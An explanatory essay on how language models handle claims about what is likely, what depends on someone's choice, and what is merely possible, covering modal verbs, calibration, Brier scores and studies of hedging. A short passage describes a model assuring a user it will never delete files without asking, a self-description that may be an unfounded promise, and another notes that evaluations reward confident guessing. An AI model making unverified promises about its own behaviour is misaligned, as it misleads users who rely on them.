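# Training language models to tell apart what is likely, what is up to someone, and what is merely possible

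## Three kinds of claim about what may happen

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions about the future. An answer can be a claim about how likely an event is, a claim that the event depends on someone's decision, or only a claim that nothing rules it out. These claims need different evidence and have different uses, but everyday English often uses the same words for all three.

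Suppose someone asks a model whether Maya, a student, will pass next month's exam. All of these answers can be true at once:

- She has a 55% chance of passing.
- It depends largely on whether she studies.
- A flood could cancel the exam.

Maya's chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 40% if she doesn't. Someone who knows her habits puts the chance that she studies at 37.5%, so her overall chance of passing is 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.55, or 55%. The chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, and the figures for not passing already include it. The example also assumes that studying causes the 40-point difference. If diligent students merely tend both to study and to pass, persuading Maya to study might raise her chance by much less than 40 points.

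Different people need different answers. A school estimating how many resit papers to print needs the 55% figure. Maya needs the 80% and 40% figures, because she decides which one applies. The possibility of a flood matters mostly to whoever maintains the contingency plan.

### A degree, a threshold and a relation

An event is likely if it has a high probability on the available evidence. Likelihood is a matter of degree, and a 55% chance of passing an exam makes passing only slightly more likely than failing. A single result cannot show whether the 55% was right, because checking it requires a long run of forecasts and a test called calibration.

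An event is possible if the evidence does not rule it out. The flood, at 1 in 1,000, and passing, at 55%, are both possible. An event is *merely* possible, like the flood, if nothing rules it out but there is little evidence that it will happen.

An outcome is up to someone if it is open to that person's or body's choice, so that the outcome differs with what they choose. This is a relation between an agent and an outcome, so it makes no sense until somebody names the agent. Postponing the exam is up to the exam board and not to Maya. Studying is up to Maya. Passing is up to her only in part, since her choice moves the chance from 40% to 80% and not from nothing to certainty. (How much influence amounts to control is a harder question, which has its own section.)

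Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, set out the usual formal picture of uncertainty. It starts from a set of possible worlds, meaning mutually exclusive ways things could turn out. A claim such as "Maya passes" corresponds to the set of worlds where it holds. A probability is a number attached to such a set: the whole collection gets 1, and the numbers of sets that do not overlap add up. For Maya the worlds fall into four groups:

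| | Passes | Does not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Does not study | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Total | 0.550 | 0.450 | 1.000 |

Passing is possible because its column is not empty, and its probability is the column's total. The flood is a small part of the "does not pass" column. But the table doesn't show that the choice of row is Maya's. If we relabel the rows "the paper is easy" and "the paper is hard", every number can stay the same even though Maya no longer controls which row she is in. So a full set of probabilities still leaves out what is up to whom, and someone has to add that information.

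An event can therefore fit more than one of the three notions. Maya's turning up for the exam is possible, very likely and up to her. Her bursting into song halfway through is equally up to her, but merely possible. The 37.5% is an outsider's forecast of a decision that is still hers to make. Only "likely" and "merely possible" conflict, because calling an event "merely possible" implies that there is little evidence for it.

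Research on language already separates the degree from the threshold. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) explains that the logic of possibility and necessity covers "might" and "must", whereas "probably" expresses a degree of certainty. To test how models judge events, researchers also sort event descriptions into modal categories. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) defines probable events as possible and commonplace, improbable ones as possible but not commonplace, and impossible ones as breaking some law of nature. A fourth category, inconceivable, is for descriptions that may clash with the basic concepts behind such laws. The flood would count as improbable. The scheme has no separate category for choices like Maya's, so studying and not studying would both count as probable because both are commonplace.

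### Why English blurs the distinction

English marks these differences mainly with modal verbs, most of which have several meanings. Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, divides these meanings into three main families. Epistemic meanings concern what the evidence supports. Dynamic meanings concern abilities and circumstances. Priority meanings concern rules, goals and desires, and include permission. Many modal verbs can express all three kinds of meaning.

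Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, measured how often each meaning occurs. They had three people label the one modal verb in each of 4,540 utterances from a collection of everyday conversations. For each of four verbs, the table below gives an invented sentence and the paper's most relevant counts. The counts include only utterances where a majority of labellers agreed.

| Verb | Ambiguous sentence | Two readings | Labels in Owan and colleagues' data |
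|---|---|---|---|
| can | "Maya can take the exam in June." | She will be ready by then; the school allows it. | Ability 84%, possibility 12%, permission 2% |
| could | "Maya could pass." | Perhaps she will; she has the ability, if she uses it. | Ability 68%, possibility 27% |
| may | "Maya may leave early." | Perhaps she will; she has permission. | Possibility 84%, permission 12% |
| will | "I will study on Sunday," from Maya. | She predicts it; she intends it. | Prediction 62%, volition 23% |

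Agreement between labellers was 58% with eight categories of meaning and 60% with only three, so using coarser categories barely helped. Labellers sometimes disagreed because they labelled what they could infer from a sentence instead of what the verb meant. For "I may go to the store today", they often chose ability as well as possibility, presumably because someone who may go is also able to.

Negation adds another ambiguity. "Maya may not sit the exam" can mean that she lacks permission or that she might not sit it. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia entry by Kai von Fintel, explains that "not" negates the permission in the first reading and the possible event in the second. The entry presents the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory as the most influential account of modal words. On this theory, the words have only a skeletal meaning, and listeners fill in the rest from context. People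 can usually do this in conversation, where they know who is speaking and why, but a stranger reading a written forecast has less context to use.

None of these meanings exactly matches any of the three notions. An epistemic "could" leaves open whether the event is likely or merely possible. Ability and permission help make an action available to someone, and intention affects what they will choose, but "up to Maya" doesn't mean just one of these. The closest parallel in linguistics is an old dispute, reported in the same entry, over whether some modal sentences relate an agent to an action. "Sandy ought to call his mother" seems to put a duty on Sandy, whereas "There ought to be a law against double parking" puts one on nobody in particular. The dispute is unsettled, and its examples concern duties rather than choices.

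Language models pick up some of these differences. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested "may" and "must" by averaging a model's internal representations of each sense and checking which average a new example was closer to. GPT-2, a model from 2019, matched the right sense at least 95% of the time when a preceding sentence made the meaning clear. On isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, it was right on 99% of the epistemic uses of "may" but only 26% of the others, which are mostly permissions. For "must", it was right on 99% of obligations and similar uses but only 8% of epistemic ones. In both cases, the model did well on the sense that is more common in written English.

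That study is weak evidence about current systems. Its largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. The study also left out "can", "could" and "will". It does suggest that models can learn to distinguish the senses from text, and that without context a model may default to the usual sense. However, recognising a sense is easier than choosing the right claim. A model could distinguish both readings of "Maya could pass" and still fail to identify which one the evidence supports.

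### What a language model is, and what its training rewards

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every candidate next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

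Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they show it an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further, first on example questions with good answers and then on comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, describes the same broad stages of pretraining and further training to make the model an assistant, with paid workers judging which answers they prefer.

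Pretraining does not specifically train a model to distinguish what is likely, what is up to someone, and what is merely possible. It trains the model to predict the next token in text that people wrote, and what people write is a poor record of what happens. People breathe constantly but seldom mention it, an example of reporting bias that appears in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026). By contrast, a flooded exam hall makes the news even though most exam halls stay dry. Unusual events get extensive discussion, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out, and this can lead a model to treat them as likely.

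*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to distinguish three targets for a model. A model meant to match written text should produce "heads" as often as writers do in that context, which could be more or less than 60%. A model meant to guess single tosses correctly should say "heads" every time. Only a model meant to report the probability of heads should say 60%. The written frequency would equal the real one only if the text reported tosses faithfully and in proportion to how they fall, which ordinary text does not do.

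Writers mostly use "probably", "it's up to her" and "you never know" in sensible places, so a model that predicts text well has to learn a good deal about when each one fits. But this learning is a by-product of predicting text. If a careless writer put "will" where the evidence supported only "could", pretraining still rewards the model for predicting "will".

The later training does not automatically repair this. Example answers teach the distinction only if their writers took care over it. Wagner and Abend note that rewards apply to single answers, not to the spread of answers a model might give. In principle, the best policy therefore puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, although developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model. The people comparing answers may also be judging something else, such as tone. In an example from Zeng and colleagues,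 a polite email to a professor about a late assignment is preferred to a curt one.

Tests with a fixed answer key can discourage models from saying that an outcome is up to someone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing. In Maya's case, if the key accepts only "pass" or "fail", answering "she will pass" earns 0.55 points on average. "It depends on whether she studies" earns zero, though it is true and tells Maya more. A developer who wanted the second answer would have to write a reward that favours it.

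### Forecasts, advice and self-descriptions

The confusion causes different harms depending on who is asking and what they ask about. The answers below are invented, but a chatbot could plausibly produce any of them.

A resident asks a model to forecast whether the city council will approve a new tram line this spring. The model answers, "That is up to the council, so it's about fifty-fifty." The decision may well be up to the council, but it doesn't follow that the odds are even. If the council has backed the line in every earlier vote, approval may be very likely even though it is still the council's choice.

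Suppose Maya herself asks the model for advice on whether it is worth studying, and it replies, "You have a 55% chance of passing." That is a fair forecast for an outsider, but it is nearly useless to Maya because it averages over the decision she is trying to make. It hides the 40-point difference that studying would make to her chance of passing.

Suppose a user is about to give a model access to a folder and asks whether it might delete anything. The model replies, "I will never delete a file without asking you first." This is a claim about the model's own future behavior, though the user hears it as a promise. It could be an accurate prediction or only a likely-sounding one, and nobody can tell which from the wording. To find out, someone would have to give the model files and watch what it does.

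## What is likely: probability and calibration

A probability expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives Maya a 55% chance of passing should think 55 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she passes. The number depends on the person's evidence. A teacher who has marked Maya's practice papers might say 70% while a stranger says 50%, and both can be reasonable, even though Maya will either pass or fail.

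Her result can't show that either number was wrong, so researchers check many forecasts together. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, use the standard definition of calibration: for every p, a fraction p of the answers to which a model gives probability p should be correct. They sort the answers into bins of similar probability and compare each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. The average gap is the calibration error. Estimating it takes many forecasts. Even if each of 100 students had exactly a 55% chance of passing, independently of the others, anywhere from 45 to 65 of them could easily pass.

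### The Brier score

The Brier score for each forecast is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 0.55 forecast that Maya will pass scores 0.2025 if she passes and 0.3025 if she fails.

A forecaster who wants a low score should state exactly what they believe. Suppose they believe the probability is p and say f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². So the score they expect is:

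p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over the last term, p(1 − p). The other term, (f − p)², is zero when f equals p and positive everywhere else, so reporting p, the forecaster's actual belief, gives the lowest expected score. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For someone who believes 55%, saying 55% gives an expected score of 0.2475, and saying 100% gives 0.45.

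Some sensible-looking scores lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and y, the expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)f, which falls as f rises whenever p is above one half. Someone who believed an event was 55% likely would then minimize their expected penalty by claiming 100%.

The formula also shows that a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster made a mistake. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 55% chance still scores 0.2475 on average, because the outcome is uncertain.

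### Calibrated but uninformative

Imagine 1,000 students with the same figures as Maya. Of these, 375 study and have an 80% chance of passing, and 625 don't and have a 40% chance. About 550 pass. Two forecasters predict each student's result:

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall pass rate | 55% for everyone | Yes | 0.2475 |
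| Who studied | 80% for 375 students, 40% for 625 | Yes | 0.2100 |

Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a teacher with time to tutor only some of the students can't use the first set to choose them. The second set is sharper, which in statistics means that it better separates likely passes from unlikely ones. This sharpness improves its Brier score but doesn't affect its calibration error.

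Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to state its confidence in its own arithmetic. The training data was about 10,000 of its answers to addition and subtraction questions, each paired with how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. They then tested it on new types of question. On questions with several correct answers, GPT-3 had a better Brier score (0.220) than a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence (0.341). On multiplication and division, the two scores were nearly equal (0.155 for GPT-3 and 0.153 for the baseline), and the baseline's calibration error was less than half of GPT-3's, even though the baseline couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones.

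Later papers report the same problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that well-calibrated models do not necessarily give lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their right ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it answers.

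### Three numbers called a model's probability

Researchers use at least three different numbers as a language model's probability. If the question is whether Maya will pass, they are:

- The string probability, which the model gives to a particular piece of text, such as "She will pass."
- The sample share, which is how often the model predicts a pass when someone asks it the same question many times.
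- The stated number, such as "55%", which the model writes in its answer. This is one form of verbalized uncertainty.

The probability of a model's exact wording, the share of its samples that predict an outcome, and the probability it states when asked can differ widely. A model might give the string "She will pass" a probability of 10%, because other wordings such as "Yes" or "Maya should pass" are also possible. It might also predict a pass in all 100 of 100 samples, because a pass is always its best guess, yet give 55% when asked for a probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats all three as distinct signals, and the hedging words in an answer as a fourth.

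A language model can state a probability for an event, but the probability it assigns to a string of words does not measure how likely the event is. *Express Your Doubts*, by Wagner and Abend, gives several reasons for this. One is that an event can be described in many ways, and the probability is split among the descriptions. Software can group the descriptions by meaning and add up their probabilities, but it isn't clear which group an answer like "probably heads" belongs in.

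Another reason is reporting bias. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, which presumably explains why earlier research found models biased towards describing bananas as green.

The most important reason, which also underlies their coin example, is that a model that aims to be correct should give its best guess every time. Wagner and Abend apply this to two models asked when Mark Bils was born. One says "March 22, 1958" and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If that date is the best guess available, its string probability, added up over different wordings, should be close to 100% in both models, even if the date had only a 30% chance of being right. Many researchers would call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider that a category error, because the string probability isn't meant to match the chance that the date is right.

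The sample share has the same weakness. Sampling is a common way to estimate string probabilities when a company doesn't reveal them, so the share also measures what a model tends to say.

Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state the probability, since the most accurate reply is then the probability itself. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage, because they come directly from what the model has learned and don't depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. That is a good reason to use them to study what a model would write, but they are still probabilities of sentences, not of exam results.

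### How good are the stated numbers?

Asking a model for a probability only helps if it gives a good one. In 2022, Lin and colleagues were the first to show a model expressing calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language, which required special training. Chatbots now give a number on request. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), these numbers can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences, although changing the prompt does not reliably fix overconfidence.

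Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability have given conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method does better can depend on how researchers measure performance, even when the answers are identical. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions and found the two methods about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Both results are very poor, since an error of 0.561 means that confidence and accuracy were 56 percentage points apart on average.

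The confidence that models report is usually too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Those models are small, but size isn't the only cause. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, can make calibration worse.

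Nearly all of these tests use questions that already have an answer, such as exam or trivia questions, so they measure a model's confidence that it is right rather than its ability to estimate the probability of a future event. *OpenEstimate*, a benchmark that asks models for probability distributions over real-world quantities, comes closer. Across six leading models, the estimates were about as informative as five observations from the underlying data, which would help someone who has no data but add almost nothing to a thousand observations. The models' confidence was only weakly linked to their accuracy.

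### Chance, ignorance and choice

Two forecasts of 50% can be uncertain for different reasons. If a fair coin is about to be tossed, the uncertainty comes from chance, and nothing anyone can look up will improve the forecast. If the coin has already landed under a cup, the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and lifting the cup would settle the matter. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

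Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate in language models. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) counts unfamiliar topics as a source of epistemic uncertainty, which developers can reduce by giving the model documents to consult. It counts ambiguous questions as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. But it concludes that these two categories are not enough to describe what happens in a language model.

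It can still be useful to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes research in which a measure of epistemic uncertainty could flag confidently wrong answers that an aleatoric measure might miss. The sum of the two measures was the best guide to whether a model's confidence was trustworthy.

An undecided choice fits neither category, at least for the person making it. Suppose it is Saturday night and Maya hasn't decided whether to study on Sunday. She can end her uncertainty by making up her mind, not by waiting for a coin to land or lifting a cup. For a friend, Maya's decision is a case of missing knowledge, and more information could sharpen the 37.5% forecast that she studies. Maya could work out the same 37.5% about herself, but it wouldn't settle what she should do.

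Maya can't look up what she will do, even if the state of her brain already settles it and she is merely ignorant of the answer. She still has to compare an 80% chance of passing with a 40% one and choose. A reader who sees only "50%" doesn't know whether to wait for the toss, look under the cup or make a decision.

### Do confidence words match the model's confidence?

Most answers express uncertainty in words such as "probably" and "perhaps". For these words to be useful, they have to match the model's confidence, and readers have to interpret them the way the model uses them.

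Early results were discouraging. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases to trivia prompts. GPT-3 got 47% of the questions right after phrases like "I think it's" and only 40% after phrases like "I'm certain it's". The model may have been copying patterns in its training text, since on question-and-answer websites expressions of uncertainty tend to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions.

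In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to answer exam questions and express their certainty. Of the confidently worded answers, 47% were wrong. They also showed 25 people the opening words of answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but the last result is about people, so a model that leaves out a hedge will probably still sound sure.

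These studies judged the wording by whether answers were correct or by how people understood it. A model might instead use hedges consistently in its own way, so that "perhaps" always goes with the same level of confidence, even if not the level a person would expect. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to hedge its answers, then sampled 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the original. Fewer contradictions counted as higher internal confidence. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

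A model's own pattern of hedging was only a weak guide to its confidence. Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same averages were applied to a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different hedges were also close together, although the models' confidence in individual answers ranged from about 0 to 1.

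Most models did rank their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. Here are the rank correlations for five models, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation:

| Model | Including answers without a hedge | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
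| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

So with most of these models, a reader can learn much more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it is.

Liu and Cohan measure internal confidence by agreement among samples, which is open to a serious objection. A model that always gives its best guess will agree with itself even when it has good reason to doubt the guess, and this method would then count a justified "perhaps" as a mismatch. Wagner and Abend reject the same reading of agreement in similar earlier work. Liu and Cohan's results show that hedges are a poor guide to how consistently a model answers. The results are less conclusive on whether hedges track the chance of being right, and in several models a hedge's average confidence rose and fell with accuracy across sets of questions. Liu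 and Cohan also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before answering may do better.

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) avoids having to measure internal confidence by putting all the evidence in a story. For example, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two of them, the toy "must" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Eight open models from 2024 chose between such words in 150 stories.

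The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 51% to 72% of the time, and the four with 70 or 72 billion were right 80% to 95% of the time. Adults in earlier research scored 97% to 100% on similar tasks. The weakest model got 51% of single questions right but only 2% of matched pairs, which means it almost always gave the same word whatever the evidence. All the models did better when "must" was correct, and they often failed to choose "may" when more than one box was left.

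In a second experiment, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where a character misses something that happens. Accuracy was between 36% and 73%, and no model got all eight questions about a story right more than 6% of the time. The models were much better at reporting facts than beliefs. Even the larger models did poorly on this task. They did so much better with "may" and "must", however, that current models may have closed that gap.

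### Do people read the words the same way?

In a 2026 study in *npj Complexity*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared how people and several language models interpret 17 phrases that express probability. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0, assigned a probability to each phrase in dozens of scenarios, and their answers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the 17. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, whereas GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. Models and people agreed closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than the newer GPT-4 was. Ballon describes these results in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, written for the University of Southern California institute where Kejriwal works.

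Kejriwal (2026) says in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, an article about the study, that a model might use "likely" for an 80% probability while a reader takes it to mean 65%. That goes a little further than the experiment, which had models read the word and doesn't show that they write it when their own confidence is 80%. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a model's confidence when it uses a given word varies from task to task.

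*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reached a more favourable conclusion. Each model assigned probabilities to 11 expressions, given without context, which were then compared with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did, and disagreement was widest on "possible".

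They also gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

Both studies found that models tend to read "likely" as stronger than people do. They differ on how much this matters, perhaps because they used different models and because one supplied scenarios and the other single words. Context has a large effect. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that seven of ten models matched the typical human reading better than individual people did on average. But as Petridis and colleagues point out, it also found that models gave a phrase a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to, much more so than people did. A model summarising someone else's forecast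 could therefore mix in its own opinion without saying so.

Writing a number next to the word would solve most of the problem for readers. It wouldn't make the number any better.

### What a calibrated 55% leaves out

Suppose a model has none of these faults, and its 55% for Maya is perfectly calibrated and understood. It gives 55% to every student at her school and to every applicant to a college that admits 55% of its applicants by lottery. In the long run, 55% of each group succeed, and the average Brier score is 0.2475 for both.

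At the school, a student like Maya can raise her chance to 80% by studying, while at the college nothing an applicant does changes the chance. More forecasts of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because the Brier score uses only the forecast and the result, and neither records what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Even if the 55% is exactly right, Maya can't learn from it that she can change her chance.

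## What is merely possible

Saying that a flood could cancel Maya's exam means only that nothing rules out a flood. How much she learns from this depends on what counts as ruling something out, which can be understood in at least four ways.

### Four senses of "possible"

- An event is conceivable if someone can imagine it, or at least make sense of the description.
- It is logically possible if the description doesn't contradict itself.
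- It is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it.
- It is possible for all one knows if nothing one knows rules it out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility.

For most everyday events the four senses agree, but some cases pull them apart:

| Claim | Conceivable | Logically possible | Physically possible | Possible for all Maya knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood will cancel next month's exam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
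| A flood cancelled last month's exam, which Maya remembers sitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone lifts a feather by thought alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone lifts a feather using the number five | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| The googolth decimal digit of pi is 7 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Lifting a feather by thought would break the laws of physics, but it is easy to imagine. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) contrast it with lifting a feather "using the number five", which would make no sense under any laws of physics. They call such descriptions inconceivable. A reader can make sense of the second description by supposing that "the number five" is the name of a hair dryer, but then it describes a different event.

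Mathematics produces the opposite mismatch, in which something that could never have been true is still possible for all anyone knows. Nobody has computed the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). If that digit is a 3, then on the usual view of mathematics it could never have been a 7. But until someone finds out, it might be a 7 for all anyone knows, and 10% is a sensible probability. The same is true of a true conjecture that nobody has proved yet. Mathematicians can reasonably say that it might be false until someone proves it, and the proof then shows that it never could have been.

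This fits poorly with treating probability as a number attached to a set of possible worlds. If no possible world has a 7 in that place, the claim should have a probability of 0%, not 10%. So the worlds in a forecaster's set must be ways things could be *for all the forecaster knows*, and some of them may really be impossible.

The digit also shows why conceiving of something doesn't prove it possible. Anyone can imagine a computer printing a 7, whatever the digit is. *Is This Just Fantasy?* mentions a famous argument in the philosophy of mind that depends on inferring that something is possible because we can conceive of it. The argument starts from the premise that we can conceive of "philosophical zombies", beings physically like us but with no inner experience, and concludes that the mind could be distinct from the body.

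Forecasts and advice mostly need the epistemic sense, because a forecaster has only the available evidence to go on. It is also the only one of the four senses that depends on what a person knows. A stranger who knows nothing about last month's exam can't rule out that a flood cancelled it, but Maya can.

### What "merely" adds

Calling a flood *merely* possible means that it could happen, but no evidence raises its probability much above zero. An unknown digit of pi has a 10% chance of being 7, because there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them, so a 7 is more than merely possible.

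There is no exact cut-off for what counts as merely possible, and a merely possible event can still deserve attention. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood is too small to change how Maya studies, but an airline could not stay in business for long if one in 1,000 of its flights crashed.

It also matters whether anyone has looked for evidence. If a hall has hardly ever flooded in decades, its record is good evidence that a flood next month is unlikely. Before a new drug is tested, a doctor may be able to say only that it could damage the liver, but if 1 in 20 similar drugs does so, the probability is about 5%, and the lack of a trial doesn't lower it. If a model writes "could" about both the flood and the liver damage, it hides a large difference in risk.

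### What people mean by "can" and "possible"

In ordinary use, saying that something "can" happen suggests much more than that nothing rules it out. Teigen and Filkuková (2013) reported in *Can > Will* that people's predictions of what "can" happen are extreme, yet people believe them to be probable.

Suppose students with Maya's practice scores usually get about 62 marks in the exam, with a range from 50 to 74. If someone asks how many marks Maya can get, her teacher may well say 74, though hardly any of those students get that many. This is correct as a statement about the upper limit, but a parent who hears "Maya can get 74" may expect something close to it.

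*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments on forecasts of global warming, sea level and similar topics. Participants used "can" for the highest values in a range, whatever their actual probabilities. They also believed that outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The effect appeared in Norwegian and English, and also with "possible", "could" and "may".

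Juanchich et al. describe experiments in which people used "will" and "certain" for the other end of the range, the minimum outcome. That outcome had only a 5% to 10% chance, although both words normally convey nearly 100%. Presumably people meant "at least". Maya will almost certainly get at least 50 marks, even though she is unlikely to get exactly 50. Similarly, "can get 74" probably means "up to 74", in which case the listener's mistake is to treat an upper limit as a forecast.

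The word "possible" is especially vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reports that people use and interpret it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If the chance of a flood cancelling an exam were 1 in 1,000, a reader who took "it's possible that a flood will cancel the exam" to mean 42% would overestimate the risk by a factor of 420.

Most readers know that floods are rare and would probably adjust. Ulmer and colleagues summarise research finding that people give such words a lower probability when the event is rarer and a higher one when the consequences are worse. For example, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. Something similar may happen when people read drug leaflets. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About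 Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen found that people thought the side effects a product "can" have were more frequent than its intended benefits.

Language models learn from text by people who use the words this way. A model that writes "temperatures could rise by 5 °C" may be using "could" as a person would, and its readers may still overestimate the probability.

### String probabilities and modal categories

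A model could use "possible" as loosely as people do and still distinguish ordinary events from far-fetched and impossible ones. Hu and colleagues compared how models and people make these distinctions. They wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each an ending for every modal category.

In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. In the second, 50 other people rated how likely each event was on a slider, which the researchers coded from 0 to 100.

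| Category | Ending for "chilling a drink using" | Responses that matched the researchers' category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. People called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. They also called 12% of the impossible events improbable, so even the boundary between possible and impossible was unclear.

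People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rated the probability of both at almost zero and the two sets of ratings were statistically indistinguishable. So they can't have been sorting the events only by how likely they seemed. This counts against the simplest theory of modal categories, in which each category is just a range of probabilities.

The improbable events are a poor match for "merely possible", though. Their average rating is near the middle of the scale, and one of them, chilling a drink with snow, has surely happened somewhere this week. A flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance would belong much closer to the bottom.

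The third experiment tested string probabilities in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each ending, the researchers computed the surprisal, −log P(ending | opening), averaged over the ending's tokens. Less probable text has higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1 in 10 has a surprisal of 2.3, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9.

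In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Word frequency can't explain this, because inconceivable endings such as "yesterday" were more common in ordinary text than the others. A baseline that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four categories.

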